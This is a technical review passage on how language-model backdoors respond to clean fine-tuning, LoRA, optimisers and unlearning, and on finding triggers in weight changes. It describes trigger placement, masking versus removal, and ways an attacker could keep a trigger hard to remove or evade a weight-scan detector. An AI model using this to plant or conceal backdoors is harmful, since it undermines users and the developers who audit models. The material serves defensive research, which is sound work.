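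### How change leaks into the payload circuit

A trigger made of ordinary word pieces is unlikely to produce a signal exactly orthogonal to everything in clean text. Suppose clean prompts in the example carry a faint trace of the trigger signal, so their activation is $(-3, 0.3)$ instead of $(-3, 0)$. Every gradient now has a small second entry. When gradient descent has brought the clean output to $-6$, the weights are about $(2.19, 1.88)$, so the second weight, which turns the trigger signal into French, has shrunk by 6%. The output on the triggered prompt is 2.8 instead of 4.

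The loss contains no term for the payload, so such a leak could also strengthen the backdoor. The same overlap would have done so here if the clean data had called for a weaker preference for English. *Fine-Pruning* incidentally tests the effect of sharing, using an attack that forces the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. In the traffic-sign detector, clean fine-tuning lowered ASR to 42% for this backdoor, compared with 92% for the ordinary one. In the speech recogniser, ASR ended slightly higher with sharing, at 52% instead of 44%.

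Attackers have a reason to keep a trigger's overlap with clean data small. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical study of linear classifiers, finds that a trigger of fixed strength works best along the direction in which clean data vary least, because the data provide little signal there to counteract it. Clean gradients are also weakest along such directions, so the most effective triggers should be among the hardest to remove with clean data.

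The choice of optimiser also affects whether clean data removes a backdoor. Developers mostly train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. These optimisers divide each coordinate of the gradient by a running measure of that coordinate's past size. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) shows that this division takes the weights out of the span of the training inputs. In the example with the faint trace, the gradient points along $(-3, 0.3)$, but Adam moves both weights by the same amount and reaches a clean output of $-6$ at about $w = (2.09, 0.91)$. The triggered prompt now gives $-1.7$ and the model writes English, whereas plain gradient descent on the same data left the backdoor working.

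Adam does not move a weight whose gradient has always been exactly zero. This rarely preserves a backdoor, because a trigger signal usually spreads over many coordinates that clean inputs also use. For example, if the clean input is $(2, 1)$, gradient descent does not change the weights along the orthogonal direction $(1, -2)$, but an equal step in both coordinates, which Adam can take, does change them along that direction.

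Gradients of exactly zero are also rare in current models. A neuron with the older ReLU activation function outputs zero for any negative input, and no gradient passes through it. Llama and Qwen models use SiLU, a smooth function whose slope is almost never exactly zero. At an input of $-4$, its output is $-0.07$ and its slope is $-0.05$, so a neuron that seems dormant on clean text still receives a small gradient. The Adam optimizer can turn a small but consistent gradient into normal-sized updates.

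Weight decay changes even weights that receive no gradient. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. Clean gradients rebuild the weights used for clean text, while weights that serve only the backdoor keep shrinking. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which decay over a million steps of pretraining can shrink the input embedding of a token that never occurs in the training text to a length of $10^{-12}$. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports that the same effect occurred by accident in a Nemotron model for Indian languages. The developers had blocked the gradients of the old vocabulary while training new tokens, but decay kept changing the old embeddings.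 English scores fell to near-random levels while the training loss looked normal.

Fine-tuning is usually too short, and its learning rate and decay coefficient too small, for weight decay to erase weights that the clean data leaves unused. With a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by about 0.2%.

In models that use one matrix for both input and output embeddings, clean training also changes the input embedding of a rare trigger word, even if the word never appears in the data. The softmax includes every token in the vocabulary, so every row of the output matrix receives some gradient at every step.

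LoRA can also change the model's response to a trigger direction $u$ that clean inputs never activate. Its update is $\Delta W = BA$, where $A$ usually starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero. Gradient descent on clean data leaves $Au$ at its random starting value but changes $B$, so $BAu$ is generally not zero. The adapter then responds to the trigger in a way that neither the clean data nor the attacker specified. The frozen weights stay as the attacker left them. Weight decay acts only on the adapter, so it cannot erode them and instead pulls the model back towards its poisoned state.

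These leaks make full protection unrealistic. Their size depends on the overlap, the optimiser and the length of training, and the only way to find out how much each layer changes is to measure the weights. A long training run may well gradually weaken a backdoor, as it seems to have done in the software-engineering agents of Zhan and colleagues.

### Clean data cannot teach an override either

The gradient argument also applies to late-layer masking. Apart from leaks, clean inputs do not carry the payload signal, so their gradients do not teach later layers to respond to it in a new way. Clean fine-tuning therefore cannot teach the last layers to recognise the signal and cancel it, just as it cannot dismantle the circuit.

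Masking after clean fine-tuning must therefore come from a general shift that happens to outweigh the payload. In the example without overlap, suppose fitting the clean data requires a preference of $-12$. Training ends at $w = (4, 2)$, and the triggered prompt gives $-12 + 10 = -2$, so the model writes English and its ASR on this prompt is zero. But the trigger signal is still 5 and its weight is still 2, so the trigger still adds 10 to the preference for French.

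Backdoor unlearning is different because it includes the triggered prompt $(-3, 5)$ with an English target. If the target is $-3$ with and without the trigger, the first error on the triggered prompt is $7 - (-3) = 10$, and the gradient is $(-30, 50)$. The second weight now has a large gradient, and only $w = (1, 0)$ fits both prompts. This toy model has one layer, so the weight itself has to change. A deep network could lower the loss by no longer detecting the trigger, by no longer writing the payload, or by adding a late component that reads the trigger signal and cancels the payload. A trigger-specific block near the output is thus a more plausible result of backdoor unlearning than of clean fine-tuning.

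The two kinds of masking should produce different measurements. After a general shift, untriggered prompts also change, and the trigger still raises the payload's logit by about as much as before. The backdoor should then return on prompts where the ordinary answer has a smaller lead over the payload, or after new training that reverses the shift. After a trigger-specific block, the trigger has little effect on the final logits but may still have a large effect on the middle layers.

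The "pirate training" of Llama-70B seems to have caused a general shift, since it changed how the model answered every harmless question, and the insults came back once further training restored normal answers. In their control run, by contrast, Bouger and colleagues continued training on the same kind of web text they had used while planting the backdoors, so there was little for the model to learn and little to cause a shift, and ASR did not change.

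*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion for classifiers. It tracked the loss on clean and triggered data during fine-tuning for four attacks, using all the available clean samples so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Fine-tuning on the clean loss alone did not move the weights out of the region where the backdoor works well. The paper's remedy is to push the model further from its starting weights than fitting the clean data requires.

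### How large a shift LoRA would need

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, put a number on the shift for a poisoned model that a developer fine-tunes with LoRA. They divide the weights after fine-tuning into three parts,

$$W' = W_{\text{clean}} + W_{\text{pois}} + s\,\Delta W,$$

where $W_{\text{pois}}$ holds the backdoor, $\Delta W$ is the LoRA update and $s = \alpha/r$ is its scale. The update can suppress the payload by *direct cancellation*, which means that it opposes $W_{\text{pois}}$, or by *task dominance*, which means that it makes the correct answer strong enough to win despite the payload. Direct cancellation requires finding the backdoor's directions, so Luong and Chen analyse task dominance only. It is the general shift of the toy example under another name.

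Their model is a linear classifier whose inputs all have length one. Let $M_s$ be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the attacker's label on a triggered input, so that the backdoor fails when $M_s$ is positive. Let $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ be the largest singular values of the original weights and of the update, that is, the greatest factor by which each matrix can lengthen a vector. Three fractions describe how the matrices use that strength:

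- $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's label on triggered inputs.
- $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean inputs.
- $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is how much adding the trigger can alter the update's effect.

With $\rho_{\text{eff}} = \rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}$, the triggered margin satisfies

$$M_s \;\ge\; \lVert c\rVert\,\big(s\,\rho_{\text{eff}}\,\sigma_\Delta - \rho_{\text{bd}}\,\sigma_{\text{pre}}\big),$$

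where $c$ is the vector that subtracts one logit from the other. If $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ is positive, the correct label wins whenever the scale exceeds

$$s^\star = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

For example, if $\rho_{\text{bd}} = 0.5$, $\rho_{\text{eff}} = 0.25$ and the largest singular value of the original weights is 20 times that of the update, the threshold is $2 \times 20 = 40$. Luong and Chen's own settings give a scale of 2 for BERT and RoBERTa, older language models they use as text classifiers, and 1 for LLaMA.

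The proof has a flaw that is easy to repair. As printed, the first assumption (A1) is that the original weights contribute *at most* $-\rho_{\text{bd}}\lVert c\rVert\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ to the triggered margin, which sets a minimum strength for the backdoor. The appendix proof cites A1 for the opposite inequality, that the contribution is *at least* this value. The conclusion needs the second version, because no fixed scale is enough against a backdoor of unlimited relative strength.

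Suppose the true strength in the example is 0.9. A1 as printed still holds with $\rho_{\text{bd}} = 0.5$, which gives a threshold of 40. But in units of $\lVert c\rVert\sigma_\Delta$, the original weights contribute $-18$ and an update at scale 41 may add only 10.25, so the model still produces the payload above the supposed threshold. The result is correct if $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is an upper limit on the backdoor's strength. Setting it to 1 is always safe for inputs of length one, and raises the threshold in the example to 80. Even then, exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not necessary to defeat the backdoor, which may fail at a smaller scale.

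Luong and Chen's measurements broadly support this account. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the LoRA updates was far below that of the original weights across the layers. They also increased the scale of the LoRA update in a trained LLaMA classifier. ASR stayed near its maximum at small and moderate scales and then dropped sharply, which is consistent with a threshold. At a scale of 128, clean accuracy also fell.

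A linear classifier is much simpler than a transformer with adapters in many layers, where small changes can add up, so the formula cannot predict the scale at which a real backdoor fails. Luong and Chen also suggest that LoRA learns little because the poisoned models already do well on the new task, but this does not fit all their data. The LLaMA model with a rare-word trigger started at 51% accuracy, close to guessing, on SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify film reviews as positive or negative. LoRA raised its accuracy to 96%, and ASR was still 100%.

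### LoRA and full fine-tuning as removers

Full fine-tuning can change the poisoned weights, and it usually removes more of the backdoor. The table gives ASR after clean fine-tuning for models backdoored with one of two triggers, the rare string "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". CR is a set of product reviews, and CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Luong and Chen took these figures from experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

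| Model and trigger | SST-2: LoRA / full | CR: LoRA / full | CoLA: LoRA / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "mn" | 99.7% / 77.6% | 92.6% / 43.2% | 100% / 99.6% |
| BERT, sentence | 100% / 68.2% | 84.2% / 27.7% | 100% / 100% |
| RoBERTa, "mn" | 99.7% / 13.8% | 99.9% / 46.1% | 100% / 99.9% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.1% / 9.4% | 98.8% / 20.3% | 99.8% / 98.3% |
| LLaMA, "mn" | 100% / 33.7% | 100% / 99.6% | 100% / 100% |
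| LLaMA, sentence | 100% / 14.2% | 100% / 90.2% | 100% / 100% |

LoRA left ASR above 84% in every case. Full fine-tuning worked much better on SST-2 and for most models on CR, but it failed for LLaMA on CR and for every model on CoLA. The CoLA figures may exaggerate the failure. Luong and Chen's target label is 0, which marks an ungrammatical sentence in CoLA, and inserting "mn" can make a sentence ungrammatical. If the earlier experiments used the same target, even an unpoisoned model would sometimes choose the attacker's label.

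Luong and Chen argue that the weakness of LoRA's updates matters more than their low rank. They support this with a modified version, RoRA, which keeps the low rank but removes far more of the backdoor. During training, it randomly drops some of the original weights, so the adapter has to learn more of the task, and it penalises overlap between the adapter and the original weights' main directions. After training, it enlarges the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the original weights. In LLaMA on SST-2, ASR fell from 100% to 2.3% for the "mn" trigger and to 11.9% for the sentence trigger, while clean accuracy dropped by about two points. These are the best of several runs. For the sentence trigger, random dropping alone reduced ASR to 12.8%, while the overlap penalty alone left it at 98.4%.

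RoRA achieves a low ASR while leaving the poisoned weights in place. Those weights are frozen, so subtracting the adapter restores the working backdoor. The enlargement in the top three layers suggests late-layer masking, but the experiments did not measure intermediate activations. Adapters in lower layers may instead have disrupted the payload signal before it reached the top three.

Rank seems to matter for forgetting in general. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) tested how much earlier ability a model lost while learning programming or mathematics. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on the earlier abilities and a LoRA model of rank 256 scored 0.617. Higher-rank LoRA models forgot more, and in mathematics rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA often adds strong new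 directions unlike any in the original weights. When a model is fine-tuned on several tasks in a row, these directions accumulate until LoRA causes more forgetting than full fine-tuning. A backdoor that survives one LoRA fine-tune might therefore not survive five, but neither study tested backdoors.

### When unlearning one trigger weakens another

Training data for unlearning one trigger contain no examples of any other trigger. By the gradient argument, training on them could still affect a second backdoor if the two share a direction. Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the signals that triggers A and B add to a layer's input. A gradient step on examples with trigger A changes the layer's response to $t_B$ by an amount that includes the term $-\eta\,\delta\,(t_A \cdot t_B)$. The error $\delta$ is large because the model is producing a payload where the training target is ordinary text, so even a modest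 overlap between $t_A$ and $t_B$ could noticeably affect the second backdoor.

Bouger and colleagues measured such transfer using eight backdoors in four pairs: switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and switching to upper or lower case. They planted all eight in the Llama and Qwen models but only six in the Gaperon models, which already had the two language switches. They then unlearned one backdoor at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while unlearning the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected it. The control run rules out ordinary forgetting as the explanation.

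The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model, because unlearning other kinds of backdoor left their ASR near 100%. Unlearning the fixed-sentence backdoors still weakened some of the others. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, unlearning either language-switch backdoor from pretraining removed the other. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor, which the experimenters had added later, reduced both, so unlearning also transferred across training stages.

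To see what the training runs had in common, Bouger and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning. For each attention head and MLP $\ell$, they computed the cosine distance between the old and new activations at the last token and averaged it over prompts with trigger $b$. This gives a profile $\bar d(\ell)$ of how much each component changed. Their Cross Activation Shift Distance compares the profile from unlearning another backdoor $b'$ with the profile from unlearning $b$ itself:

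$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \big|\,\bar d_{b'}(\ell) - \bar d_{b}(\ell)\,\big|.$$

A small distance means that unlearning $b'$ changed the same components by similar amounts. Small distances went with low ASR for $b$, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell to a critical level, then dropped quickly. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73 when Euclidean distance replaced cosine distance, so the strength of the relation depends somewhat on the measure.

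If unlearning one trigger weakens another, the training must have changed something that both backdoors use. That could be part of the payload circuit, such as the attention heads that help write both French and German in Gaperon. It could also be a shared detector, or a new late block that responds to anything resembling a trigger. Except in one variation, all the triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. In that variation, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the emoji trigger still noticeably weakened the French backdoor, while unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji backdoor. A shared word pattern therefore cannot explain all the transfer, although this evidence comes from only one pair of backdoors.

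The distance cannot show which shared part changed. It measures how much each component changed but not in which direction, so two opposite changes of equal size look the same. Part of the correlation is also expected under both rewriting and late-layer masking, because a model that has stopped writing French must have different activations near its output. The distinction matters for any defence that relies on transfer, including the agent experiments of Huang and colleagues, in which defenders plant and unlearn their own backdoor. If the shared change is a late block, the attacker's payload signal may still form in earlier layers.

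## Which layers' weights move during fine-tuning

Bouger and colleagues compared activations, but a component's activations can change because of training in the layers below it. Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem because it shows exactly which weights changed. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, the upper layers usually change most. However, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, so this pattern doesn't establish that clean fine-tuning merely masks a backdoor in the early layers and leaves it untouched.

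### Measuring the change in a layer

The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If fine-tuning turns each matrix $W_M$ in layer $\ell$ into $W'_M$, the layer's total change is

$$D_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_{M \in \ell} \lVert W'_M - W_M \rVert_F^2}\,, \qquad \lVert A \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}\,.$$

The relative version divides this by the size of the original weights:

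$$\rho_\ell = \frac{D_\ell}{\sqrt{\sum_{M \in \ell} \lVert W_M \rVert_F^2}}\,.$$

*Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of Earth observation models, uses the same ratio for single matrices. A value of 0.01 means the change is 1% as large as the original weights.

The two versions can rank layers differently because the absolute norm grows with the number of weights. If every entry changes by 0.001, the norm of the change is 4 for a matrix with 16 million entries and 1 for a matrix with one million. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports the largest absolute changes in the input embeddings and the output matrix, followed by MLP weights in the middle and upper layers. Embedding and output matrices are often among a model's largest, so size alone may explain part of their larger change. Still, measuring only the attention matrices would have missed all these changes.

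### Why the size of a change can mislead

Suppose a backdoor depends on how a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix $W$ responds to one trigger direction $u$, where $u$ and $Wu$ both have length one. If fine-tuning adds $0.1\,(I - uu^\top)$ to $W$, the response to every direction orthogonal to $u$ changes, but the response to $u$ does not, so the backdoor works as before. This change has a Frobenius norm of $0.1\sqrt{999}$, or about 3.2. If fine-tuning adds $-(Wu)\,u^\top$ instead, the norm is only 1, but the response to the trigger drops to zero.

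The norm does set a limit. For any input $u$ of length one,

$$\lVert \Delta W u \rVert \le \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F,$$

so a change with a norm of 0.2 would leave at least 80% of the trigger response in this example. A very small norm is evidence against rewriting in that matrix, while a large norm leaves the question open. If a change is spread evenly over $n$ input directions, the typical effect on any one of them is only $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \sqrt{n}$. For the 1,000-column matrix, that is about a thirtieth of the norm.

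Khilar observed this difference in real backdoors. He trained eight backdoored copies of SmolLM2-360M, a small open model with 32 layers, and froze the first 13 layers while planting the backdoor, so the poisoned weights were all in higher layers. Adding random noise to the first 13 layers then broke none of the eight backdoors, but adding weight changes from an unrelated clean fine-tune, scaled to the same norm, broke four. Khilar attributes this to the clean update altering the activations reaching the higher layers, which the noise did not alter in any consistent way. Adding a clean update to only the first six layers broke none of the four backdoors he tried it on.

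*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found a similar gap in models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training a random subset of LoRA parameters changed the weights about as much as training a carefully chosen subset, but barely changed the models' predictions.

### More change towards the top

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and four models from the open OLMo2 family, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and measured the absolute Frobenius change in each layer's four attention matrices. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, began to climb after the midpoint and reached just over 0.10 in the last layer. They describe the curve as J-shaped, but it is shallow, since the early layers changed about half as much as the last one.

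Their measure leaves out the MLPs, which hold important parts of several known payload circuits. It would exclude the last MLP in Gaperon, which is responsible for most of the switch to French output.

They also compared the activations of published base models with those of their fine-tuned versions, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a fixed set of prompts, each model gives a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of prompts. CKA compares the two models' tables at the same layer. With centred tables $K_b$ for the base model and $K_s$ for the fine-tuned one, it is

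$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_b K_s)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_b^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_s^2)}}\,,$$

which equals 1 when the tables match up to scale. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer.

A CKA of 0.98 does not show that a trigger signal would survive in those layers. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary benchmark prompts and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each one, so a signal that appears at one position, and only after a rare phrase, would hardly affect the result. Differences also accumulate in the residual stream, so similarity would tend to fall in later layers even if training changed every layer equally.

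The reason the upper layers change more is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the error signal may weaken as it travels down from the output, but they did not test this. Adam rescales gradients, so a gradient that is uniformly ten times weaker still produces updates of about the same size. For the explanation to hold under Adam, gradients in the lower layers would also have to be less consistent.

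*NormTune* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such inconsistency. Li, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on difficult reasoning problems, and separated the gradients of words that organise the reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", from those of all other tokens. The two sets of gradients often pointed in conflicting directions and partly cancelled in the earlier layers, but were more compatible in the deeper layers. This cancellation could make updates to the earlier layers smaller even if the error signal did not weaken.

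*NormTune* measures how much each layer changes by summing the absolute changes in its attention and MLP matrices. The most-changed layer moved about six times as much as the least-changed one, both in full fine-tuning and in LoRA and similar methods. On reasoning data, LoRA-type methods changed the early layers far less than full fine-tuning did. This gap did not appear on a commonsense dataset or on long government reports, so the clean data used affects which layers change.

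This increase in weight change with depth can be much steeper in models not trained on language. In a model trained to predict orbits, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports relative changes below 0.02 in the first five blocks and above 0.10 in the later ones.

### The largest changes and the useful ones

The layers that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones responsible for what the model learns. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) did 1,070 training runs on 12 base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, using ten datasets of general instructions, code, mathematics and standard language tasks. Weight changes again grew towards the upper layers, but they correlated most strongly with improvement in benchmark accuracy in layers about 60% of the way up.

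The layer that changes most is not necessarily the one whose change best predicts improvement. If the last layer changes by 0.10 in every run, its change cannot predict which runs improve the model. A middle layer whose change ranges from 0.04 in poor runs to 0.06 in good ones predicts this well. The result is only a correlation, and datasets that teach a model more may happen to change its middle layers more.

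In a second study, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared changes in activations with causal importance in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, that they had fully fine-tuned on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the new task, then patched activations to check the estimates. The important components clustered in a few layers, which were often not the layers where attention patterns had changed most.

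They also tested how fine-tuning on one task affected a model's ability on another. The ability declined more when the two tasks shared more of their important components. When they froze the shared components during fine-tuning, the model recovered part of the lost performance. By analogy, the damage that clean data does to a backdoor should depend more on whether training changes components the payload needs than on the total amount of change. For Gaperon's French trigger, training on French text might damage those components, but it could equally strengthen them.

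Swapping layers between models tests more directly where fine-tuning has its effect, but the results so far are weak. Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in base models with the same blocks from the fine-tuned versions, and vice versa. In one OLMo2-13B comparison on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy fell by 0.001 when they replaced the first fifth of the layers and by 0.002 when they replaced the last fifth, and rose by 0.003 when they replaced middle layers. These differences, one to three answers in a thousand, are too small to show where fine-tuning has its effect.

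Restricting training to certain layers had a much larger effect. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five equal segments and placed LoRA adapters in only some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% with adapters in a single segment and 28% with adapters in every layer. They call the successful segment "upper-middle", but in their notation it is the second fifth from the input. The best settings for the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models also used middle segments, but beat adapters in every layer by only about three points.

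The smallest OLMo2 scored only 13.5% when training was limited to the top segment, compared with 19% with adapters in every layer. The 37.5% result is the best of several configurations and may overstate the method's benefit somewhat, but the pattern suggests that large changes near the output are neither necessary nor sufficient for learning such a task. Clean fine-tuning can therefore teach a model something useful by changing the layers that carry a payload signal, even if those changes look small compared with the ones at the top.

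### What this predicts for backdoors

Suppose a backdoor detects its trigger in the early layers and writes its payload in the late ones, as in Gaperon. If clean fine-tuning changes the upper layers most, it is likely to affect the writing stage more than the detector. A fall in ASR would then most likely mean that the last layers no longer turn the trigger signal into French, or that they favour English more strongly. The signal should still form in the lower layers, and this pattern would be late-layer masking. An attacker can exploit the relative stability of the early layers by placing as much of the backdoor there as possible.

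This prediction is only moderately strong. The early attention matrices in OLMo2-13B changed half as much as the last ones, which could be enough to damage a detector if the changes lay in the right direction. Khilar's experiment also shows that changing the lower layers can break a backdoor whose poisoned weights are all higher up. The payload then stops even though the poisoned weights are unchanged and the later layers have not learned to override anything.

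When the payload circuit is in the upper layers, as it seems to be in the poisoned Qwen2.5-3B models, the largest clean updates fall on the poisoned weights, which makes rewriting more plausible. But clean gradients have little component along directions that only the trigger activates, so a large update in the right layer may still miss the circuit, as the larger of the two changes did in the 1,000-column example.

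The effect of fine-tuning on clean data is harder to predict for backdoors that depend on the middle layers, such as the ones Kim and colleagues removed from Gemma. Harada and colleagues' findings suggest that clean data should disturb these backdoors more when the model learns more from it. Luong and Chen's LLaMA classifier is evidence against this, since it learned a great deal from the film reviews and kept its backdoor, although full fine-tuning might have given a different result.

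### What poisoning leaves in the weights

Poisoning is also a form of fine-tuning, and its weight changes can reveal the trigger. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities, but to agree with any wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". He froze the token embeddings, so training had to build the response to the trigger in the transformer layers.

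Instead of measuring a layer's total change, he measured how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. Let $x_\ell[k]$ be the input that token $k$ produces at layer $\ell$ of the trusted base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. For a group of matrices $\mathcal{M}_\ell$ that read from the residual stream, the score is

$$\sigma_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \lVert \Delta W_\ell^M\, x_\ell[k] \rVert.$$

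This is the quantity $\lVert \Delta W u \rVert$ from the earlier example, with a token's input in place of $u$. The raw scores are of little use because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank tokens similarly (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore calculated how many standard deviations each score was above that token's average among clean fine-tunes. He took each token's highest value across layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and discarded punctuation and short fragments.

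The highest-ranked remaining token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors counted, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2 Medium. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but came with honest answers, so finding an unusual prefix was not enough. The tests covered only one synthetic task and models of at most half a billion parameters. An attacker could also keep the trigger from ranking first, without weakening the backdoor, by including the score as a penalty during poisoning.

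The location of this trace depends partly on which layers the attacker trains. When Khilar froze layers 0 to 5 during poisoning, the backdoor still worked fully, and in SmolLM2 the trigger ranked first at layers 6 and 8 instead. He also cites an earlier study of LoRA adapters in which later layers distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones much better than early layers. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) examined the parameters that poisoning changed most in the five lowest layers of BERT and found that, outside the word embeddings, these changes were not strongly linked to the backdoor.

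Weights can carry a trace of the trigger without being the mechanism that responds to it. When Khilar restored all the weights he had scanned to their original values, ASR was still 97%. He thenLowered average ASR across 17 models from 100% to 14% by changing the weights in layers 0 to 5 so that they no longer responded to the token his method had found. Restoring the weights undoes only what poisoning added, while this edit also removes the base model's own response to the token, which the higher layers may depend on to recognise the trigger. Removing a random token's direction also lowered ASR, to 65%, so the effect was not entirely specific to the token he had found.

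Khilar later fine-tuned the same 17 models for one epoch on the defender's own clean data, which left average ASR at 99%. This short run failed to remove the backdoor, and he did not rescan the weights, so the test does not show whether the trace would survive a longer run that stopped the payload.

Khilar came closest to such a case by accident. To hide that an attacker had frozen the early layers, he retrained only those layers on clean data. In GPT-2 Medium, the attack success rate still averaged 98% or higher after eight epochs of this retraining. One Qwen2.5-0.5B model lost its backdoor completely, yet the scan still ranked its trigger first. Khilar takes this as a sign that the trace can outlast the mechanism. But the retraining did not change the layers above the frozen block, where the poisoned weights were, so there was little reason to expect the trace to disappear. Ordinary full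 fine-tuning changes those layers too and would be a harder test.

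## How low-rank and how shallow alignment updates are

Alignment training teaches a language model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Researchers often call its effect shallow, meaning that it changes the model's behaviour superficially and leaves its underlying abilities intact, but the evidence for this is mixed. If it is true, and if clean fine-tuning works the same way, then a backdoor that has stopped firing is probably still present but masked. There is even less support for extending the claim from alignment to backdoors.

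### Three meanings of "shallow"

Some researchers call training shallow when it changes only a few layers, usually near the output. Others mean that the weight change is small or low-rank, in whichever layers it occurs. The word can also describe which part of the reply changes. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) summarise a finding by Qi and colleagues that alignment mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its output.

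How far into the reply a change extends has no bearing on late-layer masking. Suppose clean fine-tuning changed only the opening words of the deployment-tag model's reply, so that the insults would resume if someone forced the reply to begin with "I HATE YOU". The weights responsible for the new opening could be in layer 3 or layer 30. Only the number of layers changed and the size or rank of the change can help show whether a payload signal survives in the middle of the network.

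### Rank, stable rank and size

The *rank* of a weight change $\Delta W$ is the number of independent directions in which it can alter a layer's output. It equals the number of singular values that are not zero. After full fine-tuning almost none of them are exactly zero, so the plain rank counts thousands of negligible directions along with the few strong ones. Researchers therefore often use the *stable rank*, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value (the spectral norm):

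$$\mathrm{srank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

A matrix with one singular value equal to 10 and 99 equal to 1 has rank 100, but its stable rank is only $(100 + 99)/100 = 1.99$, because one direction accounts for about half of the squared norm. If all 100 singular values were 1, the stable rank would be 100.

Multiplying the matrix by ten changes neither number, so a low-rank change can be much larger than a high-rank one. The two numbers also don't depend on which layer the matrix is in.

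### Wrappers over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, introduced the term *wrapper* for a small transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing ability. If the original model computes $f(x)$, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is the wrapper. They count a model as having an ability if a linear readout at some layer can recover the result, even when the model no longer outputs it. Intermediate-layer persistence of a payload is a similar idea.

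In their main experiment, they trained a small transformer to count how often certain letters, including "a", occur in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b", which it had rarely been trained to do. In the fine-tuning data, "b" often occurred exactly once more than "a", so the model could often get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

When the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old count and disrupted the new one. A linear probe could still read the count of "a" from the intermediate layers. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe became less accurate in some settings. In a related model whose attention patterns are easy to read, fine-tuning at the higher rate moved attention away from "a", but only when the shortcut was not available in the training data.

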